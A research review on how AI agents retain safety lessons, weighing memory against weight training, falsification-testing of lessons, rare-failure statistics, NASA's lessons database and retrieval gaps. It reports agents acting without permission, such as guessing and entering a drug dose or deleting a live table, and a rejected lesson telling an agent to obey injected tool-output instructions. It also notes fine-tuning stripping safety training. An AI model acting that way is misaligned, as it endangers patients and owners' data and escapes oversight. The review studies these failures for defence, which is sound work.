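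Suggestibility only partly explains which models benefit from memory. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, its rank correlation with the gain over no memory was 0.402. With the gain over retrieved questions and answers, it was 0.077, indistinguishable from zero. The PubMed dataset, where models judge whether technical medical statements are true, shows one reason. Five of the six models had a suggestibility above 95% there, yet the full memory changed their accuracy by between −2.8 and +3.6 points, because critiques of other medical questions rarely contained the fact they needed. None of these datasets measures safety, so the study supports the general claim that the benefit depends on the model but doesn't show how often an agent would obey a safety lesson.

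### Caution that context brings out

A study by Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, supports the idea that context directs dispositions already in the weights. They gave seven models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to twenty ordinary tasks such as listing files or checking a balance. Every model was safer after the ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 5.7% of the time at the start and 57.8% after twenty tasks, while Gemma4-26B, the safest model, acted safely 82.9% of the time at the start and 91.8% after twenty tasks.

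The earlier jobs contained nothing about safety, so the models' caution must already have been in the weights, and the jobs somehow brought it out. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that a history of agent tasks activates an "agent persona".

This gives little support to the case for training, because it also means that the safety a developer trained into some models was largely missing at the start of a session. If unrelated text can make an agent safer, a test of a safety lesson should include a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Otherwise, researchers may credit the lesson with an effect that any text would have had.

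### Does safety training last?

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether the effects of safety training survive later training for a different purpose. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B looked up the patient's orders, guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it. It scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

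All 19 open-weight models that Plaut first ran had this tendency to act at the first opportunity, although their developers had trained many of them to refuse harmful requests in chat. Plaut therefore had to train models to be safe before testing whether that safety would last. Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same task to make the better output more likely relative to the worse. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained first on pairs ranked by safety, then on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and always used a different model to score the tests than to rank the training pairs.

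After safety training, the same Qwen model asked the user for the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. To measure how much of such a change survives, Plaut compares three versions of each model. S has had safety training only, H has had helpfulness training only, and S,H has had safety training and then helpfulness training:

persistence = (Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

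For example, if H scores 1.20, S scores 2.70 and S,H scores 2.46, persistence is (2.46 − 1.20) / (2.70 − 1.20) = 0.84. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the safety gain, and a value of 1 would mean that it had preserved all of it. The average was 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, hardly any of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, with average persistence of 0.11 in one setting and 0.04 in the other.

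The second round of training left 84% of the safety gain intact. A company that keeps fine-tuning its agent needs this durability against changes to the weights. But the result doesn't show whether the agent would still ask about doses after a year of use, in a hospital with different software, or when an attacker tries to talk it out of asking. An agent with frozen weights never goes through the second round, so we can't compare the 84% with any figure for how long a lesson lasts. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general.

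Across all the training configurations, the safer a model became, the less helpful it became, with a linear fit that explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once only produced another point on the same line, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. The experiment leaves open whether a one-sentence lesson about asking for missing doses would have worked as well with less loss of helpfulness. The dependence argument would be much stronger if an untrained Qwen had guessed the dose after being given that lesson.

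Other results suggest that training needn't have such serious drawbacks. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and found fixes for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. One of the ten was privacy violation, so training can improve the same kind of judgement that LiSA's written rules improved. But these improvements were on known benchmarks, which won't include a company's unusual rule about its test database.

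### Lessons against fine-tuning

The cleanest way to settle the dispute would be to collect an agent's own safety failures, write lessons from them for one copy, fine-tune another copy on the same failures, and compare the two over long use. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest one on safety is SafeHarbor's comparison of written rules with fine-tuning, which used the same ready-made dataset for both and found neither consistently better.

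*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) offers a closer comparison for ordinary mistakes. It measured how many of an agent's initial failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, each method could recover. The main method trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each failure and retrieves the relevant adapter on a later task. The paper compared this with a file of written lessons and with a single adapter trained on all the failures together, in a smaller and a larger size.

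| Method | Initial failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each failure | 27.7% |
| Written lessons | 18.1% |
| One pooled adapter, smaller | 16.7% |
| One pooled adapter, larger | 14.6% |

Written lessons did about as well as the pooled adapters, which are closest to ordinary fine-tuning, and clearly worse than separate adapters. Changing the weights therefore helped only when the system kept the lessons apart and looked up the right one. But a system that looks up adapters can also pick the wrong one, which is one of the main weaknesses of written lessons. Administrators also can't read an adapter and correct it.

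### Replies from the other side

One set of weights can't hold the conflicting rules of different companies, which is the most practical objection to relying on training. Each company could train its own version, but Hassell and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs a lot of labelled data and access to the weights, which users of a closed model usually lack. Training a general habit of checking local rules and keeping the rules in text would avoid much of this difficulty.

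Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) built a similar system for ordinary tasks in *CoMem*. They note that retrieved memory is specific but limited to what has been stored, while memory in the weights generalises but has only the task description as input. They trained a model to read retrieved cases and predict how the next attempt might fail.

Further training can also weaken or remove safety that was trained into the weights. Plaut reviews earlier studies in which a few adversarial training examples removed a chat model's safety training, and others in which harmless data weakened it. Plaut's own result differs, perhaps because it concerns careful action rather than refusal. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that even when the weights stay intact, a well-trained model can meet a hazard unlike anything in its training, and then nothing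 outside the model stops the action. A permission system that blocks deletions without the owner's approval works regardless of the agent's dispositions. This supports hard limits, but not retrieved lessons, which the agent is free to ignore.

It is also hard to check what training has achieved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, but acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though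 it was published without redactions. On these terms, reviewers can test the company's reasoning but can't independently establish what training did to the models.

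## The view that lessons work only if tested and maintained

The effect of a single written lesson is fairly easy to measure, whereas the effects of training are hard to determine. A developer can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the sentence "confirm with the owner before deleting a table" and compare the results. A third group of researchers builds on this by treating a lesson as a guess drawn from a single episode, which a system should test before storing and keep checking afterwards.

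*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that every update should pass validation before entering an agent's memory. *MemGuard* (2026) also attaches the validation results to each memory and keeps using them to decide whether to retrieve, summarise or archive it. Such checks are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls validation "the missing gate" between writing a memory and using it.

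### Maintenance in case-based reasoning

Developers of case-based reasoning systems reached a similar view in the 1990s. Most had assumed that a system should store a new case after every problem it solved. The 2005 survey *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* describes how, once these systems went into long-term practical use, searches slowed down as the stores grew and some cases contradicted others. Maintenance then became a field of its own, although some of its methods were older. *Maintenance of Case Bases* (Juarez, Craw and colleagues, 2018) reviews fifty years of its algorithms.

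Leake and Wilson (1998), in *Categorizing Case-Base Maintenance*, proposed a framework for comparing maintenance policies, which Wilson and Leake (2001), in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners*, refined and extended. The main questions carry over easily to a lesson store:

| Question | Possible answers | Example for the deletion lesson |
|---|---|---|
| What data does the policy use? | None, a snapshot of the store, or a record of changes over time | How often owners reply, month by month |
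| What triggers maintenance? | A schedule, a condition such as a failure or a full store, or a person's decision | The agent deletes a live table despite the lesson |
| What does it change? | The search keys, the contents or the usage records | The wording, to include storage buckets |
| How does it make the change? | During or between tasks, to one entry or many | Between tasks, to this lesson only |

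ReasoningBank just adds every new lesson, which is the simplest policy in this framework. Wilson and Leake observed in 2001 that most case-based systems did the same with their cases.

They knew of no research except their own that used a record of changes over time, which they considered the most informative kind of data. Suppose the deletion lesson has worked forty times and failed five times. Those totals make it look fairly reliable, but a record over time might show that all five failures happened last month, after the company changed its database, and that the lesson no longer works.

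Maintenance can also happen before anything goes wrong. Wilson and Leake give the example of a software company that adds cases to its help-desk system before launching a product. They also say that the maintenance rules need updating, since a company's goals and circumstances change.

### What untested lessons do

The researchers behind *When Should Agents Remember?* ran a preliminary study of the naive method, which stores every lesson untested. They compared the agent with and without each lesson on four groups of cases. In the database example, these would be:

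- the original clean-up, with small variations
- tasks that follow the same pattern but look different, such as removing a live table called "old_orders"
- boundary cases that look similar but call for different behaviour, such as removing a scratch table
- tasks that the agent could already do

Many lessons helped with tasks that followed the same pattern but did harm in boundary cases. The researchers rated each lesson's specificity and found that broad lessons without clear conditions did more harm, both in boundary cases and in tasks the agent had already mastered. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, even when it kept only those that improved the original episode. Rerunning the clean-up to see whether the agent now asks the owner would therefore be a poor test of the lesson.

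Some of the harmful lessons were good advice but too broad. When the researchers added a condition limiting when the advice applied, these lessons could do less harm and keep much of their benefit.

### Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution

The same paper turns these findings into a procedure called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. After an episode, a model proposes up to three lessons and writes each one in four parts. For the deletion lesson, they might be:

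- Precondition: the task involves deleting a database table.
- Behaviour change: find the table's owner, ask for approval and wait for the answer.
- Expected effect: the log shows an approval before each deletion.
- Verifier: a script that checks the log and the final state of the database, and gives the agent a score from 0 to 1.

The system temporarily gives the agent the lesson and tests the agent on three sets of cases called probes. By default, eight transfer probes check whether the lesson helps in new cases that meet its precondition. Sixteen falsification probes are designed to make the lesson fail. They include cases near the edge of the precondition, cases just outside it, and decoys that resemble the original episode but need a different response. Sixteen regression probes come from tasks the agent can already do. The probes are archived tasks, variations on the original episode,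 or cases invented by a language model. The system discards any that the verifier can't score reliably.

For each probe x, the system calculates the change in the verifier's score:

Δ(x) = score with the lesson − score without the lesson

It stores the lesson only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The average Δ over the transfer probes is at least 0.03.
- At most 5% of the falsification probes fail, meaning that the score drops or the expected effect is missing.
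- The average loss over the regression probes is at most 0.01, with improvements counted as zero so that they can't cancel out losses.

These thresholds are stricter than they look. A single failed falsification probe blocks a lesson, because one failure in sixteen is 6.25%. If the verifier gives only a pass or a fail and the agent runs each probe once, a single lost regression task also blocks it.

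If a lesson helps in some cases and does harm in others, and a narrower precondition would separate the two, the system rewrites the precondition, builds new probes and repeats the test. If the lesson fails again, the system rejects it. For each stored lesson, the system keeps a running average of how often the lesson fails to have its expected effect, and stops retrieving it if that average exceeds 0.10.

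### The deletion lesson on trial

Suppose that without the lesson, the agent deletes a live table in two of the eight transfer probes, and that with the lesson, it always asks first. But in three falsification probes, before removing a scratch table it has just created, the agent with the lesson waits for approval from an owner who doesn't exist. In one regression probe, a nightly clean-up that used to finish without help gets stuck in the same way.

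| Measure | Limit | First version | Narrowed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer gain | at least 3% | 25% | 25% |
| Falsification failures | at most 5% | 18.8% (3 of 16) | 0% |
| Regression damage | at most 1% | 6.3% (1 of 16) | 0% |

All four failures involve tables that the agent itself created. The system can therefore narrow the precondition to "the task involves deleting a table that the agent did not create during this task", and the lesson passes the second test.

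In a similar case from the experiments, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule", even when the user wanted a second event or a cancellation. The rule failed three of sixteen falsification probes. The system then narrowed it to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event. The narrower rule failed none of the probes, and the transfer gain fell only from 10.4% to 7.6%.

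Another lesson told the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped with several transfer probes but failed five of the sixteen falsification probes, some of which contained malicious instructions. The system rejected the lesson because no narrower precondition would have separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

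### Results against other methods

The researchers compared their method with other ways of learning from experience. ACE keeps revising a written playbook based on feedback, A-Mem organises memories into linked notes, and MemoryBank lets memories fade over time. In the table, "harmful lessons" is the share of stored lessons that made the agent worse at tasks held back for testing, whether or not they endangered anybody.

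| Method | Model | Transfer gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification-gated | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| ACE, updated during use | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| Falsification-gated | GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| A-Mem | GPT-4o-mini | 9.9% | 13.2% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| MemoryBank | GPT-4o-mini | 4.2% | 25.7% | 6.6% | 19.6% |

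With the same model, testing roughly halved the share of harmful lessons compared with the best alternative. The agent also completed more tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it completed 78.8%, compared with 68.2% for ACE.

The tests also rejected many lessons that looked useful. In one run, the system considered 380 candidates and stored 104. Of the rejected lessons, 101 had enough transfer gain to pass the first condition, so a system that checked only whether lessons help would have stored them. On average, these lessons failed 22.8% of their falsification probes. Removing the probes raised the share of harmful lessons from 3.6% to 10.6%.

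Much of the benefit depends on a good verifier. The researchers normally used programs that checked the result directly, for example by inspecting the final state of a database. When they used a language model's judgement instead, the share of harmful lessons rose to 9.4%, worse than ACE's 7.9%.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. Running forty probes with and without a lesson can take eighty agent runs for one sentence of advice, and more if the system rewrites the precondition. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a system with checks that take less computation. It checks whether an update has the right format, fits its family of tasks, rests on evidence and respects fixed policies, and merges it with similar entries. But according to the paper, these checks don't provide regression testing or a full way to undo bad updates.

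Maintenance can also damage a good lesson. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines a memory that a language model keeps rewriting as new experience comes in. A model that merges "ask the owner before deleting a table" with "ask before sending an invoice" might produce "ask before important actions", which leaves the agent to decide what is important. Under a strict version of the testing view, every rewrite would therefore count as a new lesson and need to be tested again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to recover from a premature update or deletion.

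### Rare harms

Testing works best for failures that happen often, but many of the accidents that matter most are rare. If a lesson fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
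|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A lesson that passes all sixteen falsification probes could therefore have a true failure rate of 17% on cases of that kind, over three times the 5% limit. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes a stricter rule that allows for this uncertainty, and proves that lessons passing it are very likely to meet the limits. By the paper's formula, a single lesson would have to pass 158 falsification probes in a row to show at 95% confidence that it meets the 5% limit. The main experiments used the simpler rule, which uses only the observed failure rate.

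This calculation is somewhat unfair to the method, because the system deliberately chooses difficult probes. With a budget of eight probes, targeted selection found about twice as many bad lessons as random selection. A lesson that passes sixteen difficult cases may well fail much less often in everyday use. But the proof covers only the kinds of cases that the probe generator produces, which may not include an accident that nobody anticipated.

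Low failure rates also matter more when an agent acts often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure probability. An agent that makes 50,000 deletions a year and fails 0.1% of the time would cause about fifty accidents a year. Such failures are easy to miss if each probe is run only once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent models the same prompts many times and found that estimated failure rates could start near zero and settle at a higher level only after a moderate number of repetitions.

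The test can also reject a good safety lesson. Suppose the agent deletes a live table in one clean-up out of a hundred. Even a perfect lesson would raise the average score by only one percentage point, below the required three. Adding more ordinary clean-ups to the test wouldn't increase that gain. The lesson can pass only if dangerous tables are far more common in the probes than in the agent's normal work.

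Judging stored lessons by their average usefulness creates a similar problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a minimum number of retrievals before a system considers removing a record for low usefulness. The deletion lesson would soon reach that number, but in most of those clean-ups the table would have been disposable and asking the owner would only have caused a delay. The lesson's average could therefore be low enough for the system to remove it before it prevented a disaster.

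Many safety outcomes also can't be verified automatically. A script can check whether a table still exists, but not whether an email revealed something a client expected to stay private, or whether an owner who replied "fine" knew which table the agent meant. The falsification-gated method excludes cases that its verifier can't score, so such harms don't affect the decision.

### Simulation and human review

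One response is to test lessons in a simulation. A company could copy its database, give misleading names to some of the live tables in the copy, and let the agent make 299 deletions there without risking any real data. If none went wrong, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulation was at most 1%. The main drawbacks are having to build a realistic copy and run the agent hundreds of times for one lesson.

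The result also applies to real use only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. According to *When Should Agents Remember?*, if the test cases and the real cases differ by at most ρ in total variation distance (the largest difference between any event's probability in testing and in real use), the limit on the failure rate rises by at most ρ. With a limit of 1% and a difference of 5%, the true rate could be as high as 6%. For rare accidents, the uncertainty about the simulation can easily exceed the risk the company is trying to measure.

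Companies could also estimate the risk of rare failures from the probabilities that a model gives to bad outputs, even when those outputs don't appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures these probabilities on a small set of queries and uses them to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set. This could reduce the number of tests a company needs. But the forecast assumes that the small set resembles the queries in real use, and the method is harder to apply when an agent's accident results from a long series of actions.

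People can judge outcomes that no script can check, and older case-based systems often relied on them. Wilson and Leake describe HOMER, a help-desk system in which an administrator checked new cases for redundancy and inconsistency before adding them to the central store. If an agent proposes thirty lessons a day and an expert spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take five hours. The expert also sees only the text of the lesson and perhaps the episode behind it. A reviewer could easily approve a sensible-looking lesson such as "Confirm with the owner before deleting a table" without thinking of the nightly clean-up that it would block.

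Review and testing therefore work better together. Automatic tests can show whether a lesson interferes with ordinary work, and a person can decide whether the danger justifies the delay. A company could reasonably accept that person's judgement without proof that the lesson prevents accidents if the lesson is cautious, like this one, but not if it lets the agent skip a check.

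## Whether a stored lesson reaches the decision it was written for

A lesson can pass every test and still prevent nothing if the agent doesn't have it in its context when making the decision. Organisations that kept written lessons for their staff had this problem long before language models. The best-documented example is NASA, which set up its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and put it online two years later.

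### NASA's lesson database

NASA directed its managers to consult the database before major milestones. In 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 answered. According to GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), 27% did not know the database existed. Another 22% said their projects had not searched it in the past two years, and only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it.

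The managers' reasons were mostly practical, according to GAO's *NASA* (2002). The database held more than 900 lessons on so many topics that relevant ones were hard to find, and one official said it took about two weeks to review them. In the survey, 58% of managers said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lessons at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. NASA could not tell whether the database worked, because it counted visits and searches but not the lessons projects applied.

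At least one expensive mission repeated a known mistake. NASA learned from the loss of Mars Observer, launched in 1992, that a spacecraft should send data home during critical moments. The designers of the Mars Polar Lander still left out transmission during the descent, and NASA lost the lander in 1999. The data might not have saved the lander, whose engines probably shut down too early, but it would have given investigators much better evidence of what went wrong.

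NASA later improved the search function, but managers still didn't rely on the database. NASA's Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched between 2005 and 2011 for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Twelve had never used the database, and only six of the sixteen who had called it useful. The other ten described it as outdated, awkward or irrelevant to their projects, and one had found nothing useful but could say "that we had checked this box". NASA had also relaxed its rules in the meantime, so the audit doesn't show how much the improved search could have helped under firm rules.

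### Monitored distribution

*Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (Aha, Weber and colleagues, 2001) introduced the term "lesson distribution gap" for an organisation's failure to get a lesson it has to people when and where it applies. Based on interviews at the Navy, NASA and other agencies, the paper concluded that a standalone database makes unrealistic demands on its users, who must believe that searching is worthwhile, have the time and skill to find the right lesson, interpret it correctly, and remember the database when they need it. Remembering to search is especially hard with safety lessons, because somebody who hasn't noticed a hazard has no reason to look for advice about it.

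An organisation can write its lessons into official procedures, but some lessons are exceptions that don't fit a general rule. It can also email them, but then the reader has to recall the right message weeks later. Aha and colleagues preferred to build the lessons into the software people already use for planning, an approach they called monitored distribution. A program follows the plan as it develops and shows a lesson only when the current step and circumstances match it.

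To make this matching possible, they divided each lesson into four parts:

| Part | A Navy lesson | The deletion lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Plan the medical inventory | Delete a database table |
| Conditions | The inventory is standard or a third smaller, and the climate is tropical | The agent did not create the table during this task |
| Suggestion | Add a third to the inventory | Ask the owner and wait for approval |
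| Originating event | The experience behind the advice | The deletion that stopped the order page |

The target task and conditions determine when the lesson appears. The suggestion is the recommended action, and the originating event helps the user judge whether it is justified.

An example in *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) shows why timing matters. An officer planning an evacuation has to choose a base. Well into the plan, the officer adds a step for coordinating with air traffic controllers at a civilian airfield. The program then displays a lesson from an earlier operation: military flights overload civilian controllers, so planners should bring military ones. An officer searching for "evacuation" at the start would probably not have thought to look for a lesson about air traffic controllers.

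### The evacuation experiment

Aha and colleagues tested their system on simulated evacuations. A Navy collection of 5,120 lessons included about 56 on evacuations, and they chose eleven of these. For each of 100 randomly generated starting situations, a simulated user produced one 18-step plan with the lessons and one without. A second program estimated each plan's results with some randomness, so the researchers ran every plan ten times. The system used about three lessons per plan.

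| Average result | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Total duration | 39h50 | 32h48 |
| Time until medical assistance | 29h37 | 24h13 |
| Casualties among evacuees | 11.48% | 8.69% |
| Casualties among friendly forces | 9.41% | 6.57% |
| Casualties among enemies | 3.08% | 3.14% |

Evacuations were about seven hours shorter on average, and the evacuees' casualty rate fell by about a quarter. But durations varied widely between plans, with standard deviations of more than sixteen hours. Aha and colleagues report that both time savings are significant at the weak 10% level, but their t values of 1.60 and 1.39 reach it only in a one-sided test. They report no significance test for casualties.

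The design also favoured the lessons. The researchers built the program that scored the plans around the available lessons, so following a lesson was likely to improve the score. The simulated user was never too busy or sceptical to consider a lesson. The experiment only compared having lessons with not having them, so it doesn't show that monitored distribution works better than a searchable database. It is better evidence that well-chosen lessons can help a planner who receives them at the right step.

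### Hazards that appear in the middle of a task

The NASA managers' reluctance need not be a problem for AI agents, because the program around the agent can run a search on every task. But many memory systems search only once, at the start, using the task description. The agent that is freeing up space on the analytics server may clear caches and old logs for thirty steps before it finds a large table called "tmp_orders", so the search query could not have included that table.

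*SLEA-RL* (2026) retrieves past experience at every step and also trains the model's weights. It argues that a search based on what the agent currently sees should reduce its uncertainty about the next action at least as much as a search based on the task description. By step 20 of a household task, for example, the agent's room and the objects around it may have little to do with the original instructions. This expectation is reasonable, but such a search can still retrieve the wrong lesson, such as one about removing temporary files promptly, which the name "tmp_orders" could easily bring up.

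### How often the search misses

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory systems for programming agents find the right record. They used 99 bug-fixing tasks, each labelled with the related task from a pool of 300 solved ones. When the agent browsed the full records itself, it picked the labelled one for only 22% of tasks. The best existing memory system ranked it first for 56%, and the researchers' own system did so for 69%. Another record could sometimes have been just as useful, so these figures understate how well the searches worked.

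The search method greatly affects whether stored information reaches the model. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested three ways of storing long conversations and three ways of searching them, on 1,540 questions. With keyword search, 30–46% of questions failed because the model didn't receive the information it needed. Embedding search reduced these failures to 16–21%. Pooling the results of both searches and having a language model choose among them reduced them to 11–18%. Some of these failures happened because the stored text lacked the necessary detail, so no search could have found it.

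There is less evidence about safety lessons. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores safety insights for models that read text and images. Choosing insights by similarity gave a contextual compliance rate of 87.9, compared with 80.8 for choosing them at random. Relevance helped, but random insights did nearly as well, so the test is a poor guide to how often a search finds the one lesson that would prevent an accident.

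### Lessons that agents retrieve and ignore

An agent may not use the information a search retrieves. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact had changed since the agent first learned it. An embedding search gave the agent the current value in 55 of these episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted, so the share of episodes in which the agent ignored the value is probably a little below 45%.

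This is partly because old and new values often appeared together, with nothing to show which was current. But when a task needed several facts at once, agents given complete transcripts of the earlier sessions also ignored up to half of the facts they had. They tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task.

Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller problem. Their model received relevant information but still answered wrongly on only 4–8% of all questions. Mishra and Mishra counted only episodes in which the right value was present. Calculated that way, Yuan and colleagues' figure would still be only about 6–10%, assuming that every correct answer used a retrieved memory. The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. A question about a past conversation prompts the model to use its memory, whereas an agent working on a task may not look back. Safety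 lessons are more like the agent's case, and following them often means stopping when the agent has been instructed to continue.

The most worrying results come from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four memory systems and 13 models. Corrupting the distilled lessons that agents received usually made little difference to their performance, whereas corrupting the raw records of past tasks usually did serious damage. In ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols hardly lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. Some of the benefit credited to ReasoningBank's lessons may therefore come from having a block of text in the prompt, whatever it contains.

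Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why a lesson may not change what a model does. Many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action, models give more weight to what is happening in the current task than to retrieved text, and in some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. Larger models in the same family performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

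These results seem to conflict with those of Hassell and colleagues, who found that a misleading critique could ruin GPT-5's answers. Those critiques addressed the exact question the model was answering, whereas distilled lessons are usually much more general, which may explain the difference. A model can easily ignore "be careful with important data", but "this table is still in use, so ask its owner before deleting it" specifies an action. If that explanation is right, a safety lesson should name the action to take, and the system should show the lesson as close to the decision as possible.

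An agent can also have a good reason not to act on a memory. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 customer-support episodes, it sometimes quoted the remembered refund amount correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the customer's word was the only evidence for it. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but many companies would want an agent to ask for confirmation in that situation.

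### When to deliver a lesson

Searching once per task takes the least computation and works reasonably well for advice about the whole job. But finding the right material at the start may not be enough. Chen and colleagues gave a programming agent a summary of the correct past solution before it began, and it fixed 23 of the 99 bugs, the same number as without memory. With a short document organised by the stages of the work, it fixed an average of 26.9% of bugs, compared with 24.9% without memory, though this difference could be due to chance. The document's format seems to have helped the agent absorb its content. The agent mentioned 69% of the file and function names in the short document, about half of those in a summary and about a quarter of those in a full record.

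A system can also wait until the agent needs help. Chen and colleagues withheld the detailed edits from the past solution until the agent's own attempt failed a check, and removed them after the agent had seen them once. Adding this to the short document raised the average to 27.6%, less than a percentage point above the document alone. *M-Plan* (2026), a planning system for agents, gives hints only when the agent gets stuck or tries an invalid action, because guidance at every step uses too many resources.

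These triggers suit ordinary mistakes better than dangerous ones. A command to delete a live table is valid and works the first time, so the agent never appears to struggle. For safety, the proposed action has to trigger the search, so a guard should search before any command that deletes data, sends a message, spends money or changes permissions. This takes much less compute than searching at every step, but it depends on a complete list of risky actions. The search also needs facts about the situation, such as who created the table and when somebody last read it, because the command is the same for a live table and a disposable one. Those facts serve the same purpose as the conditions in a Navy lesson.

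Always loading the lessons avoids missed searches altogether. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, compared this with selective loading in a memory system that IBM uses in its own products. On the AppWorld benchmark, the best amount depended on the model:

| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% | 148,000 |
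| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% | 263,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% | 110,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% | 166,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, selected | 55.4% | 116,000 |

DeepSeek did best when given all the lessons, but used 78% more tokens. The weaker model did better with a selection, but by only seven tasks out of 168, which is not far above what the researchers treat as noise. Selection also leaves fewer copies of the same advice taking up space.

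By default, the system keeps a small core of guidelines permanently loaded and searches for the rest. How the core is chosen matters a lot for safety. Jayaram and colleagues include a guideline only if at least three separate lessons support it, so if a company has deleted a live table only once, the lesson from that deletion would be left out of the core. Rare lessons can matter a lot in ordinary work too. Of DeepSeek's 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson, and when the researchers condensed the whole set to twelve rules, the gain fell from 9.5 percentage points to 2.9.

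A company could instead choose the core by how much harm each lesson might prevent. It could keep a few rules about irreversible actions permanently in the prompt and have a guard search for more specific lessons before each risky action. The agent could still ignore a permanent rule, especially late in a long task, so the guard's search would provide a second chance to apply it.

### Measuring delivery

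Most of these studies measure how many tasks an agent completes, which mixes up several causes of failure. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of how memory can make agents less safe, separates two of them. It distinguishes how often a search puts harmful material in front of the agent from how often the agent then acts on it. The same distinction works for useful lessons:

share of relevant decisions guided = share with the right lesson present × share of those at which the agent follows it

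Suppose the deletion lesson applies to 200 of an agent's decisions. The lesson is in the agent's context for 150 of them (75%), and the agent follows it by asking the owner in 120 of those 150 (80%). The lesson is therefore present and followed in 60% of the decisions it applies to.

None of the agent studies above reports this figure for safety lessons. Multiplying the best retrieval rate from the programming tasks (69%) by the share of retrieved facts that Mishra and Mishra's agents used (55%) gives about 38%. This is only a rough illustration because the two numbers come from different agents doing different work, but it shows how two moderate failure rates can combine to leave most decisions unguided.

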